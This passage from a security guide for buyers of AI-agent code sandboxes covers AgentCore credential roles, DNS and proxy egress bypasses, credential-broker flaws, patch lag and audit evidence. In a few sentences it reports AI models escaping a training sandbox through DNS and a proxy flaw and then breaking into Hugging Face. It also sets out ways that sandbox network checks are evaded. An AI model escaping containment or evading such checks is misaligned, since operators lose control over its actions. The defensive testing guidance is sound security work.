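They should also check which mode their interpreter uses, since the default depends on the tool that created it. AWS documents public mode as the default in its Cloud Development Kit, while the deployment tool Serverless defaults to sandbox mode. Gebala found that AWS's ready-made interpreter doesn't appear in the list of interpreters that AWS's interface returns, so an automated inventory can miss it.

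### How broad roles enlarged the loss

AWS offers a starter toolkit that deploys agents and creates their roles automatically. According to BeyondTrust, the default role could read all the account's S3 buckets (storage folders) and had full access to its DynamoDB databases and to Secrets Manager, where customers keep passwords and keys. A script that analyses one spreadsheet needs none of this access. Customers could also give the interpreter a role written for another part of AgentCore, because the parts accept the same roles.

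Unit 42 also found that the toolkit's roles would let one compromised agent read other agents' memories, download any container image in the account and run code in every interpreter. Each interpreter uses its own role, so an agent with few rights could use those of a more powerful interpreter. AWS told the researchers that these roles should "never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

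The promise of isolation probably made the problem worse. Unit 42 points out that customers often gave interpreters in sandbox mode powerful roles that they would never have given to interpreters with internet access.

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends a role with no more rights than the people who can use the interpreter, and its example covers a single bucket. The safest option is to give the interpreter no role, because then it has no AWS credentials to steal. The customer's application can put the spreadsheet into the sandbox and collect the result itself. Customers who use the Cloud Development Kit have to check whether the interpreter has a role, because the kit creates a new one if they don't specify one.

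A narrow role still matters after the April fix. Gebala warns that a role with permission to write to an attacker's S3 bucket could let code send data there, though Gebala did not test this from start to finish. A network rule that allows S3 would not necessarily stop this, but limiting the role to the customer's own bucket would.

### Choosing what may leave the sandbox

**No network** is the strongest choice and suits the spreadsheet job. *Tracekit Box* gives its microVMs no network card, so the guest can't even look up a domain name, and all data passes through a few channels the host controls. The customer has to install all packages in advance. Code can still put confidential data into its normal output, so the application has to control who sees the results.

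**A domain allowlist** permits connections only to named sites, and its strength depends on where the provider checks the name. If the provider filters only name lookups, a program can connect straight to an IP address, as AWS's *Network architecture* acknowledges. If the provider checks only the site name sent at the start of an encrypted connection, a program may get around the check by looking up a blocked site's IP address and connecting to that. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a guide to AgentCore's browser tool, therefore adds a lookup filter to the name check.

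The owner of a permitted name can evade network restrictions by pointing the name at an internal address, or by changing the address between the check and the connection. A request can also carry a permitted site's name on the outside and a different one inside. *Tracekit Box* looks up each name once on the host, checks the address and connects to that same address. It also requires the name in the encrypted connection to match the requested one.

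Like AWS, Docker overlooked DNS lookups. Docker Sandboxes, its microVM product for AI agents, applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to DNS. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), published in June 2026, code in a sandbox with internet access could look up any domain name. MITRE's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) refers users to release 0.33.0. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS.

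A second flaw in Docker Sandboxes appeared only after a restart. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) explains that Docker blocked ICMP, the traffic behind the `ping` command, when it created a network but not when it rebuilt that network after a restart. Code in a sandbox that survived the restart could then send ICMP traffic to any host. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) lists versions from 0.14.0 up to but not including 0.33.0 as affected.

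**A proxy** makes connections on the sandbox's behalf, so the provider can check and record them in one place. The proxy in *Tracekit Box* can hold a request to an unlisted site for up to two minutes while a person decides. For most encrypted connections, however, it can read only the site's name and port, so it can't distinguish a script downloading a package from one uploading the customer's data. A permitted site may also pass data on. For example, the public download service for Go packages fetches material from other addresses on request.

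**A private network** gives the customer the most control but requires the most work. The customer has to set the routes, the permitted connections and the DNS filter, and may accidentally let the sandbox reach databases it could not reach before. A separate network containing only what the job needs is safer than the company's production network.

With any of these choices, each service the sandbox may contact extends what the sandbox can reach. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that an attacker who takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can. OpenAI's models left a sandbox with a very short allowlist before breaking into Hugging Face.

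GitLab recommends blocking any functions of the service that the sandbox doesn't need, restricting where the service can connect, and alerting on unusual traffic. If the provider runs a package mirror for its sandboxes, the customer should ask what that mirror can reach and whether other tenants use it. Shorter allowlists also help. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* reports Docker's warning that a long allowlist is closer to allowing everything than it looks.

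### Metadata services and internal addresses

AgentCore delivers the role's temporary keys to each microVM through a metadata service at an internal address, 169.254.169.254. It does this in every network mode, so cutting off internet access doesn't remove the keys from the sandbox. AWS warns that any code in the microVM can read them.

Unit 42 found that this service answered requests without requiring a session token. The weakness mattered most for AgentCore Runtime, which runs the customer's own agent program, because an outsider might have tricked a faulty web application into fetching the keys. Newly deployed agents have required the token since 14 February 2026. But code already running in the guest can also request a token, so the requirement adds little protection for a code interpreter, and the possible damage depends on the role's permissions.

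The host may have its own metadata service with more powerful keys. A customer that runs sandboxes in its own cloud account must ensure that guests can't reach it. The same applies to private addresses, the host's own addresses and the provider's management network. *Tracekit Box* blocks all such addresses even if they are on the allowlist, which is a good rule to ask a provider for.

### Keeping the real key outside the guest

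Some jobs need a credential. For example, a coding agent may need to download a private repository from GitHub. **Credential brokering** lets it do so without holding the GitHub key. The guest puts a placeholder in its requests, and a proxy outside the guest checks that each request is going to GitHub, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. *Tracekit Box* makes the replacement only in one agreed part of the request. It also removes the key from any response it can read, in case the service repeats it.

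Attackers can use stolen keys before anyone notices the theft. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, automated scanners used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes.

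Keys are much harder to find in a private sandbox than in a public image, so these times are a worst case. They still show that a customer can't rely on revoking a key after discovering a leak, and that nobody should build keys into an image. In the second round, some OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to consume tokens, so restricting a key is worthwhile even when a broker protects it.

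A broker prevents code from copying the key but not from using it. Docker Sandboxes, for example, lets code in the guest request signatures from the developer's SSH key, which proves the developer's identity to other computers. According to @IT, the code can't copy this key but can use it while the sandbox runs. If a brokered database key permits deletion, a malicious script can delete the data.

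The broker also has to send the key to the right place. **CVE-2026-136998** was a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes did this. Developers can install third-party agent kits (packages of settings and tools) and approve the sites to which the proxy may send a key. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains that the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and not whether the request was going to an approved address.

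An attacker who controlled an update to an approved kit could therefore have received the developer's real key without a new request for approval. The attacker would not have had to escape from the microVM, and the log would have recorded an ordinary permitted connection, with no sign that the proxy had added a key. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

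Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key. PCQuest reports no confirmed widespread exploitation and advises users to update, review their kits and replace any key that may have leaked. Brokering is still much better than putting keys in the guest, but the customer should ask what ties each key to its destination and who can change that setting.

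### Other sandboxes and the provider's helper program

A customer's sandboxes can affect one another even without a network connection between them. Docker Sandboxes gives supported agents a shared store of skills (reusable instructions and scripts) unless the user switches it off. According to @IT, a skill changed in one sandbox becomes input for the next sandbox that loads it. Shared disks and package caches create the same kind of link. If a customer's users don't trust each other, each user needs separate sandboxes, storage and credentials.

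The provider's host must also treat the helper program inside the guest as untrusted, as Lambda's design does, because code with root access there can change or imitate it. *Tracekit Box* limits the size of the helper's messages and checks every file path in them. Its developer also fuzzed this code and other parts that read untrusted input, and found and fixed nine faults. A provider should be able to describe similar checks.

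The customer's application should also treat what the sandbox returns with caution. A message from the helper that a test passed may be false, and a returned file may contain code. The application shouldn't run such a file, or show it as a web page, just because it came from the customer's own sandbox.

Providers sometimes leave other parts of their management systems visible in the guest. Unit 42 found a web address in the guest for uploading AgentCore's logs to AWS-owned storage. AWS said this was expected and that the address allowed uploads only to one specific place. The researchers did not find a way to use it against other customers, but it prompted them to look for a way out of sandbox mode.

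### Interface keys, logs and the control plane

The key that an application uses to start sandboxes can be more dangerous than any credential inside them. Depending on the provider, someone with the key may be able to open other sessions, read their files or start copies from snapshots that contain secrets. The key should never be in a sandbox. The customer should use different keys for testing and production, and ask the provider whether a key can be set to expire and limited to one project.

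BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes an AWS permission that lets its holder run commands as root inside an AgentCore Runtime microVM and read the credentials of the microVM's role. The request bypasses the AI model and any safety rules in the agent. AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes this permission. Anyone allowed to start code interpreter sessions and run code in them can obtain the interpreter's role in the same way.

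By default, AWS's standard audit log records who created an interpreter, but not who started a session or ran code. Customers can turn on additional records that show who started sessions or ran code, and when. To see the code itself, they have to set up separate log delivery, which also stores the output, including any passwords or keys the code printed. These logs therefore need restricted access and a short retention period.

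Docker Hub, Docker's public store of container images, had a control-plane fault in how it transferred access tokens when a user turned an account into an organisation. SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse* explains that an attacker with an ordinary account could have obtained a token that worked as another user's (CVE-2026-105445). Depending on the token's rights, the attacker could have read, replaced or deleted that user's images.

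Docker fixed the fault within four hours of receiving the report on 30 September 2026, deactivated the transferred tokens and found no evidence of misuse. Customers could not have found this fault by testing their own sandboxes, so they can only ask the provider how it checks that a request belongs to the right tenant, which staff can open a customer's sandbox, and whether the customer sees a record of that access.

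### Tests for the customer's own account

The tests below cover what the customer can check. They need a disposable account with invented data, a web domain and a test server that the customer owns, and a low-value test key. The expected results apply to a sandbox that should have internet access only to listed sites.

| Test | Expected result | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up a permitted name, then a new name under the customer's own domain | Only the permitted name resolves, and the domain's server records no question | Add a DNS filter or ask the provider for one |
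| 2. Connect to the test server by name and by numerical address | Both attempts fail | The filter checks only names or only lookups |
| 3. Send a `ping` to the test server | No reply, and nothing arrives at the server | The rules cover only web traffic |
| 4. Ask the metadata service which role it offers, without printing the keys | No answer, no role, or only the role the customer chose | Remove or replace the role |
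| 5. Use that role to read a second test bucket | AWS refuses | The role is too broad |
| 6. Connect to a test service on the company's private network | The connection fails | Move the sandbox to a separate network |
| 7. Start two sandboxes and try to connect from one to the other, then look for shared files | No connection and no shared files | Ask how to separate them |
| 8. Search files and environment variables for the test key | Only a placeholder appears | The broker is not protecting this key |
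| 9. Send a request with the placeholder to the test server | The proxy blocks it, or the server receives only the placeholder | Stop using the broker and replace the key |
| 10. Revoke the interface key that started the sandbox | New requests with the key fail | Ask how long revocation takes and what happens to running sessions |
| 11. Read the logs of the earlier tests | They show who ran code, where it tried to connect and when the proxy added a key | Switch on more logging |

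Tests will detect connections the sandbox is allowed to make, such as to S3 or a package index, so the customer should list these beforehand. A failed web request doesn't prove that the network is closed. In BeyondTrust's first test, a web request failed, but the DNS query for the site's address had already reached the researchers' server.

The customer should repeat the first three tests after pausing and resuming a sandbox, after a restart, and whenever the provider announces a network change. AgentCore's behaviour changed at least three times between September 2025 and April 2026, so a result from last year may no longer apply.

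Before testing, the customer has to read the provider's rules for security testing, and those of the underlying cloud company if it is a different one, because owning the account doesn't replace the provider's permission. If a test unexpectedly reaches something that belongs to someone else, the customer should stop, keep no copy of the data and report it to the provider.

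## Checking how fast the provider patches and who tests its isolation

A customer that has tested its own account still doesn't know whether the provider has patched its hosts. To find out, it needs dates and documents from the provider and some idea of how much each document proves.

### Patch lag, worked out for one flaw

Patch lag is the time from when a fix is released to when the provider's hosts are running it. For example, AWS released the fix for CVE-2026-5747, a flaw in an optional feature of Firecracker, on 7 April 2026. A deployment that used the feature and still ran an affected version on 21 May had a patch lag of at least 44 days.

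The flaw existed before 7 April, and at least one outside party knew about it, since AWS thanks Anthropic for reporting it. But the risk usually rises once a fix is public, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. AI models make that comparison easier, and one of the escapes in the Trail of Bits test used flaws that already had public fixes.

A provider can make its patch lag look shorter by counting from a later date. Suppose Linux developers release a kernel fix on the 1st of the month, the provider's Linux distribution packages it on the 11th, and the provider installs it on the 14th. The provider can truthfully say it patched within three days, although its customers were exposed to a public flaw for 13. The provider can also choose which end date to report, because the first host may get the fix a week before the last. A customer should ask for all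 of these dates.

### Why most of the delay is in the products

A sandbox product depends on an isolation program that somebody else usually maintains, and either the provider or the program's developers can delay a fix. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured both delays. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released the fix on the same day as the public notice for 23 of their 24 recorded flaws. The fix for the remaining flaw, in runc, took 26 days.

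Those figures make the developers look a little faster than they are. They prepare fixes in private and publish the notice when the fix is ready, so the measured delay is zero however long the work took. The larger delays came afterwards, in products that had pinned one version of the isolation program and did not move to a newer one. The table shows the situation on 21 May 2026.

| Product | How it gets new versions | Published fixes it lacked |
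|---|---|---|
| gVisor | The product is the isolation program, and its releases follow the latest code | None |
| microsandbox | A new version of libkrun every one to three months | None, but libkrun had no published flaws to fix |
| Daytona, self-hosted | Through Docker's own packages | None for runc |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor 44.0, unchanged for 471 days | CVE-2026-27211, for 90 days; CVE-2026-45782, for 7 days |
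| E2B, self-hosted | A build of Firecracker 1.14.1, set as the default | CVE-2026-5747, for 44 days |
| E2B, hosted | Unknown outside the company | Unknown |

Arrakis's installation script specified a fixed version of Cloud Hypervisor, and no automatic process updated it. Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 releases while that version stayed in place. The version was 471 days old, but its patch lag was much shorter because the first fix it missed came out on 20 February 2026. A product that nobody has updated for a year will probably miss the next urgent fix too, although age alone doesn't make a version dangerous.

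E2B published two newer Firecracker builds in May, but its self-hosted installation did not use them by default. The description of one build mentions only a snapshot fix. The lag mattered only to operators who had enabled the affected feature.

A version number may not be enough to confirm that a flaw is fixed. AWS names Firecracker 1.14.1 as a release that fixes CVE-2026-1386, the flaw in the jailer. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded that fix as unverified in the same E2B build, because E2B adds its own changes and its release notes don't list them all. A customer should therefore ask about the fix by its CVE number.

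Stronger isolation did not mean faster patching. Arrakis, which uses microVMs, had the longest patching lag, while Daytona, which uses containers, had every published runc fix. A customer facing hostile tenants needs isolation that is both strong and kept patched, so neither product's default installation would have been a good choice in May.

Installing every available update can still leave known flaws unpatched. Ubuntu's runc package lacked the November 2025 fixes, and it still contained CVE-2024-45310, a limited file-system flaw, more than 625 days after that flaw was disclosed.

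Patching delays can be measured only for software that operators install themselves. A hosted provider has staff to update its machines and may well patch faster, but its customers have to rely on the provider's own claims about that.

### Fixes that come before the CVE

gVisor's habit of fixing flaws before disclosing them can leave a gap of more than a year. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced it for the four gVisor flaws published since 2024:

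| Flaw | First release with the fix | Days until the CVE appeared |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10026 | 30 October 2023 | 458 |
| CVE-2024-10603 | 12 November 2023 | 445 |
| CVE-2023-7258 | 2 December 2023 | 165 |
| CVE-2025-2713 | 23 March 2024 | 370 |

A provider that installs each new gVisor release had all of these fixes at least five months before the CVE appeared, while one that waits for vulnerability scanner alerts would have run the faulty code all that time without a warning. Because gVisor's source code is public, an attacker could have noticed the fixes before the provider did. The Linux kernel's developers also assign CVEs after a fix has shipped.

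Providers that use gVisor should update it on a schedule. Each gVisor release has a date in its name, such as release-20240325.0, so a customer who asks for the name can see how old the provider's version is.

An early fix may also be incomplete. The first two flaws in the table came partly from a predictable random number generator. In April 2026 the developers replaced the same generator in five more places, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov advise operators to watch for more CVEs of this kind.

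### Who looks for flaws before attackers do

A fuzzer sends a program enormous numbers of slightly damaged files, packets or system calls, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and records any that cause a crash. A project that does this continuously and publishes the results gives outsiders some evidence that the easy flaws are gone. The isolation programs differ widely here:

| Program | Public fuzzing | Main gap |
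|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Continuous, with results on a public dashboard | Fuzzing finds logic errors less easily than crashes |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 18 test programs for disks, networking and other parts | The project checks automatically that they compile, but doesn't run them |
| runc | Two test programs on OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software | If the setup breaks, nobody may notice |
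| Firecracker | A build option that makes it easier for others to fuzz | No fuzzer in the public code |
| libkrun | None | No public evidence of any kind |

gVisor's main fuzzer is syzkaller, which specialises in system calls and also tests the Linux kernel. Researchers from Ant Group and Zhejiang University have built another fuzzer specifically for gVisor, and report that it reached some chosen parts of the code up to 131 times as fast as syzkaller.

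runc's two test programs, judging by their names, cover user accounts and settings. The three runc flaws of November 2025 were in the code that mounts and covers files, so these tests would probably not have found them even if they had run every day.

AWS may fuzz Firecracker privately, and the build option suggests that somebody does. The lack of a public fuzzer is therefore weak evidence about Firecracker's quality, but it means customers must rely on AWS's assurances. None of the three microVM products in the study had continuous public fuzzing.

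Fuzzing also misses many bugs. Syzkaller has reported more than 5,000, according to a survey cited by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, yet PwnEscape remained in the Linux kernel from 2008 to 2026. The researchers also found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of the five recent CVEs in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor. That result understates fuzzing's value, since a flaw that a fuzzer finds before release never gets a CVE.

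A provider can fuzz the code that it wrote and nobody else will test, such as the program that reads messages from the guest or the proxy that checks outgoing connections. It can't be expected to fuzz the whole Linux kernel.

### PwnEscape as a test of providers

PwnEscape, the flaw in the host's network code, is a useful case to ask about because it affected so many operators in the same month. The main dates in 2026 were these:

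| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October | Vercel's chief executive confirms a flaw with no public fix |
| 8 October | Linux's network developers accept a fix |
| 14 October | The fix enters the main version of the kernel |
| 15 October | AWS announces that EC2, Lambda and Fargate are unaffected |
| End of October | Ubuntu and SUSE are still preparing fixes for some versions |

The first date comes from Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), the two dates for the fix from Clubic, and the last two rows from iTnews.

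Vercel announced the escape 11 days before the fix was in the main kernel. The announcement gave no technical details, but it alerted attackers that an escape existed. It also gave customers of every provider a reason to start asking questions. Yibelo, who found the flaw, writes that Vercel quickly protected its own customers, worked out which other sandbox and hypervisor providers were affected, and notified them privately. A notified provider could have acted before the public knew what to fix, so customers should ask whether their provider received the notice and when.

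Hosting companies chose different emergency measures. Clubic, citing the German news site Heise, reports that Netcup began restarting its virtualization servers to install the fix. Hetzner first added a temporary protection using eBPF, which lets an operator load small programs into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Such a filter can protect customers within hours without interrupting their work, but it misses attacks that its rules don't cover. Docker's first filter against Copy Fail missed an older route to the same flaw, and PwnEscape filters could have similar gaps. An assessment therefore needs separate dates for the temporary measure and the permanent fix.

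#### Why the fix needs a restart

A guest cannot repair its host's kernel, and iTnews reports that operators had to install a new kernel and restart each machine. ITLDC's *CVE-2026-99999*, a hosting company's advice to other operators, warns that a familiar package name does not prove that the fix is installed and active. A host can have the right package on disk and still be running the old kernel. The exact package version and the date of the last restart are good evidence. On Debian 12, for example, the fixed package was 6.1.190-1, according to Clubic.

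To patch a host, a careful provider stops placing new sandboxes on it, waits for the existing ones to finish, and then restarts it. If sessions are limited to eight hours, as on AgentCore, the host can be empty within that time. If customers keep sandboxes running for weeks, the provider has to interrupt them or leave the flaw open. A customer that needs sandboxes to run without interruption is therefore accepting a longer patch lag, perhaps without knowing it. It should agree beforehand that the provider may stop its sandboxes when a sandbox escape becomes public.

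Snapshots can also delay patches, because a snapshot of a running microVM contains the guest kernel as it was when the snapshot was saved. Every copy started from that snapshot runs the old kernel, even if the provider has since updated its hosts and standard image. Customers therefore have to rebuild their snapshots after any serious flaw in the guest kernel. PwnEscape didn't require this because it needed a fix on the host.

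### What Vercel's million-dollar challenge tested

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A bounty's rules determine how much it reveals about isolation. Vercel (2026) published unusually specific rules for the challenge in which Yibelo's team found PwnEscape. The challenge ran on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, from 18 August to 1 September 2026 and was open to any eligible researcher.

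Vercel told researchers to assume that the attacker had root in the container and full control of the guest's kernel, so breaking out of the container into the guest earned no reward. The rules covered attacks on the host, other tenants and credentials, as well as ways around the network controls. Rewards were $1,000 for the least serious flaws and rose to $25,000 to $50,000 for critical ones.

This is close to what a customer at the "hostile" level wants to know, because the researchers attacked the real service and the rules matched the boundary that Vercel sells. Vercel refused to pay for flaws that a researcher had found only by reading code, saying "we need to see the boundary break." That rule kept out speculative reports, but it may also have kept out real flaws that nobody could safely demonstrate on machines used by paying customers. PwnEscape shows this difficulty, since the team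 demonstrated only the memory leak on Vercel's live service and performed the full takeover only in its laboratory.

Yibelo writes that Vercel's final tally contained one critical finding, PwnEscape, and that Vercel called it the programme's most important report. His team also reported a separate way around the network controls. Cybernews puts the payment for PwnEscape at $50,000, the most the rules allowed for one report.

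Only one critical finding in two weeks is encouraging, especially since the fault was in Linux and not in Vercel's own setup. Yibelo found no misconfigurations in that setup and describes the service as hardened beyond normal industry standards. The maximum reward he had just received may have made him more favorable, but he would also have gained attention by pointing out a mistake. Two weeks is still a short time, since attackers can keep looking for as long as they like.

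#### Was the reward large enough?

Several security engineers told Vercel that $50,000 was not enough. One claimed that the flaw would sell for $1 million on the black market, but nobody has substantiated that figure. A firmer comparison is the $250,000 that Google's bounty programme for KVM paid for Januscape, five times as much. Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, agreed that the industry should have a fund for flaws that affect everybody.

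A single provider pays the bounty for a flaw that also endangers all its competitors. A researcher who could sell the discovery elsewhere may not report it to the provider at all. If a provider offers $2,000 for an escape and says that nobody has ever claimed it, the customer therefore learns very little.

Searching for sandbox escapes has also become cheaper. iTnews reports that the AI model's work on PwnEscape cost Yibelo's team less than $700. People directed the research, so the full cost of an attack would be higher, but such searches cost much more in 2024, when experts may have last tested a given sandbox. This alone is a reason to give recent tests more weight than old ones.

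### What auditors and testers examine

Providers are more likely to offer a certificate than a bounty report. The most common is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm judges the controls that the provider has described. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is the one to request, because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

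To check patching, an auditor typically compares the dates of a sample of updates with the provider's own policy. If the policy allowed 30 days for critical fixes, a provider that left PwnEscape open for 29 days would pass. The auditor doesn't normally try to escape from a sandbox or assess whether containers were a sensible choice for hostile code.

The report is still worth reading because it covers things a customer can't test. It may show how the provider approves staff access to production machines and removes it when somebody leaves. The customer should check that the description includes the sandbox service, since a company may have had only its older products audited. The report also lists controls that failed in the auditor's sample, called exceptions, and suppliers whose controls the auditor left out. A sandbox company that rents machines from AWS will usually leave out AWS's controls.

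ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. An outside body certifies a company after checking how it identifies its risks, chooses measures against them and reviews the results. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between, and applies only to the scope printed on it. A companion document, the Statement of Applicability, shows which of the standard's measures the company uses. One measure covers technical vulnerabilities, but the standard sets no deadline for fixing them. The certificate is a page or two long and gives a customer less to check than a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

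A **penetration test**, in which a hired team attacks the service with permission, can come closer to answering the customer's question about isolation. But many tests cover only the website and the programming interface. The customer should ask whether the testers started with root in a sandbox, whether they tried to reach a second account, and whether they could inspect a host. A tester who can read the host's settings will notice within minutes if the VMM runs as root, which an outsider might never discover.

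Even skilled testers can miss a way out of a sandbox, so a clean penetration test doesn't prove that none exists. Every earlier test that found no way out of a host vulnerable to PwnEscape had missed one. Penetration tests are better at finding a provider's own mistakes, such as an exposed metadata service or a key with too many permissions. These mistakes are common, and Linux updates don't fix them.

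**Incident reports** are often more informative than any certificate because they describe what the provider did under pressure. Daytona and E2B published accounts of Copy Fail that customers could compare with their own checks. A good report states when the provider learned of the problem, which hosts and customers were exposed, what the temporary measure and permanent fix were, and which records the provider searched for signs of an attack.

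The last item matters especially for PwnEscape, because the leaked memory left the host in outgoing packets. A provider that keeps no record of packet contents might find no trace of the leak even after weeks of exploitation. A provider's statement that it found no evidence of exploitation is therefore much more useful if the provider also says what evidence it could have seen.

### How fast is fast enough?

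The responses to Copy Fail give a rough scale, from the 12 hours Daytona reported to the two weeks CISA allowed. How fast a provider should patch depends on what the sandbox has to withstand, and the following limits are judgement calls.

At the "hostile" level, the provider should add a temporary protection or stop sharing hosts within two days of a public escape. It should deploy the permanent fix everywhere within a week after its distribution releases it. If the distribution is slow, as Ubuntu was with PwnEscape, the provider should be able to build a fixed kernel itself or keep the temporary protection in place. At the "elevated" level, two weeks for the permanent fix is defensible if other tenants can't reach anything valuable. At the "low" level, ordinary monthly updates are enough.

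A provider may not want to promise patch times in a contract, because some fixes cause failures and need testing first. The next best evidence is a record of what it did in the last three emergencies.

### Documents and dates to request

The customer should ask for the items below before signing, and for new versions each year. Some providers will want a confidentiality agreement first, which is reasonable.

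| Request | What it should contain | What should prompt another question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The provider's record for PwnEscape | The dates on which it learned of the flaw, added a temporary protection, and had the fixed kernel running on its first and last hosts | A single date, or "we are fully patched" |
| 2. The same dates for the latest serious flaw in its isolation program | The CVE number, the release date of the fix and the installation date | "None of our CVEs is critical" |
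| 3. The host software in use today | The exact kernel package, the version of the VMM, gVisor or runc, and the date of the last restart | A version number with no package name |
| 4. The patching policy | A deadline for each level of severity, when the clock starts, and what happens if no fix exists | "Promptly" or "as soon as possible" |
| 5. The rules for interrupting sandboxes and replacing old snapshots | How much notice customers get, and who rebuilds snapshots after a flaw in the guest's kernel | No limit on how long a sandbox can run |
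| 6. The SOC 2 Type 2 report | The audit period, the sandbox service by name, exceptions and excluded suppliers | A logo, a Type 1 report, or a period that ended more than a year ago |
| 7. The ISO 27001 certificate and Statement of Applicability | The scope, the expiry date and the measures the company uses | A scope that covers only an office or another product |
| 8. A summary of the latest penetration test | The testers, the dates, the days spent, their starting access, the findings and the date of the retest | A test of the website alone |
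| 9. The bug bounty's rules and results | Whether escapes and attacks on other tenants qualify, the highest reward, and the number of valid reports at each severity | Rules that exclude the host or the isolation software |
| 10. Incident reports from the past two years | What happened, who was exposed, how long it lasted and which records the provider searched | No reports, and no explanation of when it would publish one |

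A small provider without a certificate or a bug bounty can still answer the first four requests from its own records in an afternoon. If it can't say when its hosts last restarted, the customer should assume they are still running the old kernel.

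## Reaching a decision, with a worked assessment

By now the customer has set a requirement level, collected each provider's answers and run its own tests. Combining these results into one score per provider would hide the most important failures, because good marks for logging or price would offset a shared kernel in the score without reducing the risk it poses.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not calculate an overall score, because operators care about different things. They ask four questions about each product: how hard an escape is, what code in the guest can learn about the host, whether the operator can add hardening, and how promptly fixes arrive. No product passed all four cleanly. microsandbox passed three cleanly, the most of any product, but passed the escape question only with caveats, because libkrun's security is largely unmeasured. A simple count would rank it first despite that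 gap.

### The decision rule

1. Set the requirement level with the form.
2. Reject any offer with a failure that the customer can't repair.
3. For every other gap, choose a measure that closes it and add its cost to the price.
4. Compare the remaining offers on cost, exposure and how well the customer's own jobs run.

At the "elevated" and "hostile" levels, these findings rule an offer out:

- **The provider won't say what isolates a default sandbox.** The customer then has to assume a container on a shared host, which doesn't meet either level.
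- **The provider runs hostile code in privileged containers.** The customer can't remove the privileges from inside. The exception is a provider that gives each customer its own virtual machine.
- **The provider makes no commitment on patching.** A contractual deadline is best, and a dated record of past emergencies is an acceptable substitute. With neither, the customer can't estimate how long it will be exposed.

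The customer can repair most other gaps. It can switch off open internet access, replace a broad credential with a narrow one, and rebuild a snapshot to remove secrets.

### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

Some customers will still want a common scale for comparing products. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026. The table shows the taxonomy's scores for E2B.

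| Layer | Question | E2B's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the code from the host? | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Can it exhaust the processor, memory or disk? | 4 |
| 3. File system | What can it read, change or delete? | 4 |
| 4. Network | What can it connect to? | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | Can it see or steal secrets? | 1 |
| 6. Actions | Can it carry out destructive operations? | Not covered |
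| 7. Observation | Can anyone see what it did? | 1 |

A score of 0 means nothing enforces the limit, and 1 means the program can ignore it. At 2, separate software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it. At 3, the kernel enforces it and nobody can weaken it during the session. A score of 4 means the target of an attack doesn't exist inside the sandbox, such as when a guest has no network card.

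The row of scores makes it easy to see that E2B's strong microVM doesn't hide passwords that a customer puts in the guest. According to georgebuilds, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials is the most common setup and gives a false sense of security. The scale also usefully distinguishes a proxy that programs have to use from one they can bypass. Its rule for data theft is strict, counting the threat as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2.

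#### What a layer score hides

SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the project's scoring guide, rates compute isolation at 2 for a plain container, 3 for gVisor and 4 for a microVM. But a container with a seccomp filter can also score 3. Docker's default seccomp filter did not block Copy Fail, while gVisor was mostly unaffected, so two sandboxes with the same score could have differed greatly in their exposure to it.

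The scores also don't reflect patching. Under the guide's rules, Arrakis would get a 4 for its microVM even though it was missing the fix for a potential escape. None of the seven layers covers the control plane, secrets in snapshots or the number of tenants on a host. A product gets the same score whether a protection is on or off by default, although the guide requires scorers to note the difference.

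A score describes how a control should work, but a flaw can still defeat the control. TechRadar tried to score the test environment that OpenAI's models escaped from in July 2026, and found too little public information to score most layers. It gave the network layer a 2. The models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that was supposed to contain them.

The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. For example, adding a policy tool called Warden to E2B raises the credential score from 1 to 2. Combining scores this way works only if the tools cover the same routes and don't depend on each other. When Red Hat (2026) tested OpenShell, a policy layer for agents, with an injected command that tried to send out the sandbox's secrets, the proxy blocked the command. Red Hat adds that the proxy and file rules all depend on the kernel,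 so they can't protect against an attacker who takes over the kernel. The scoring guide gives a similar warning, but a customer who compares only the rows of numbers will miss it.

TechRadar points out two further gaps. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as stopping the sandbox and replacing its credentials, and the observation score doesn't measure how soon an alert reaches a person. It also says scorers inferred nearly all the entries from documentation.

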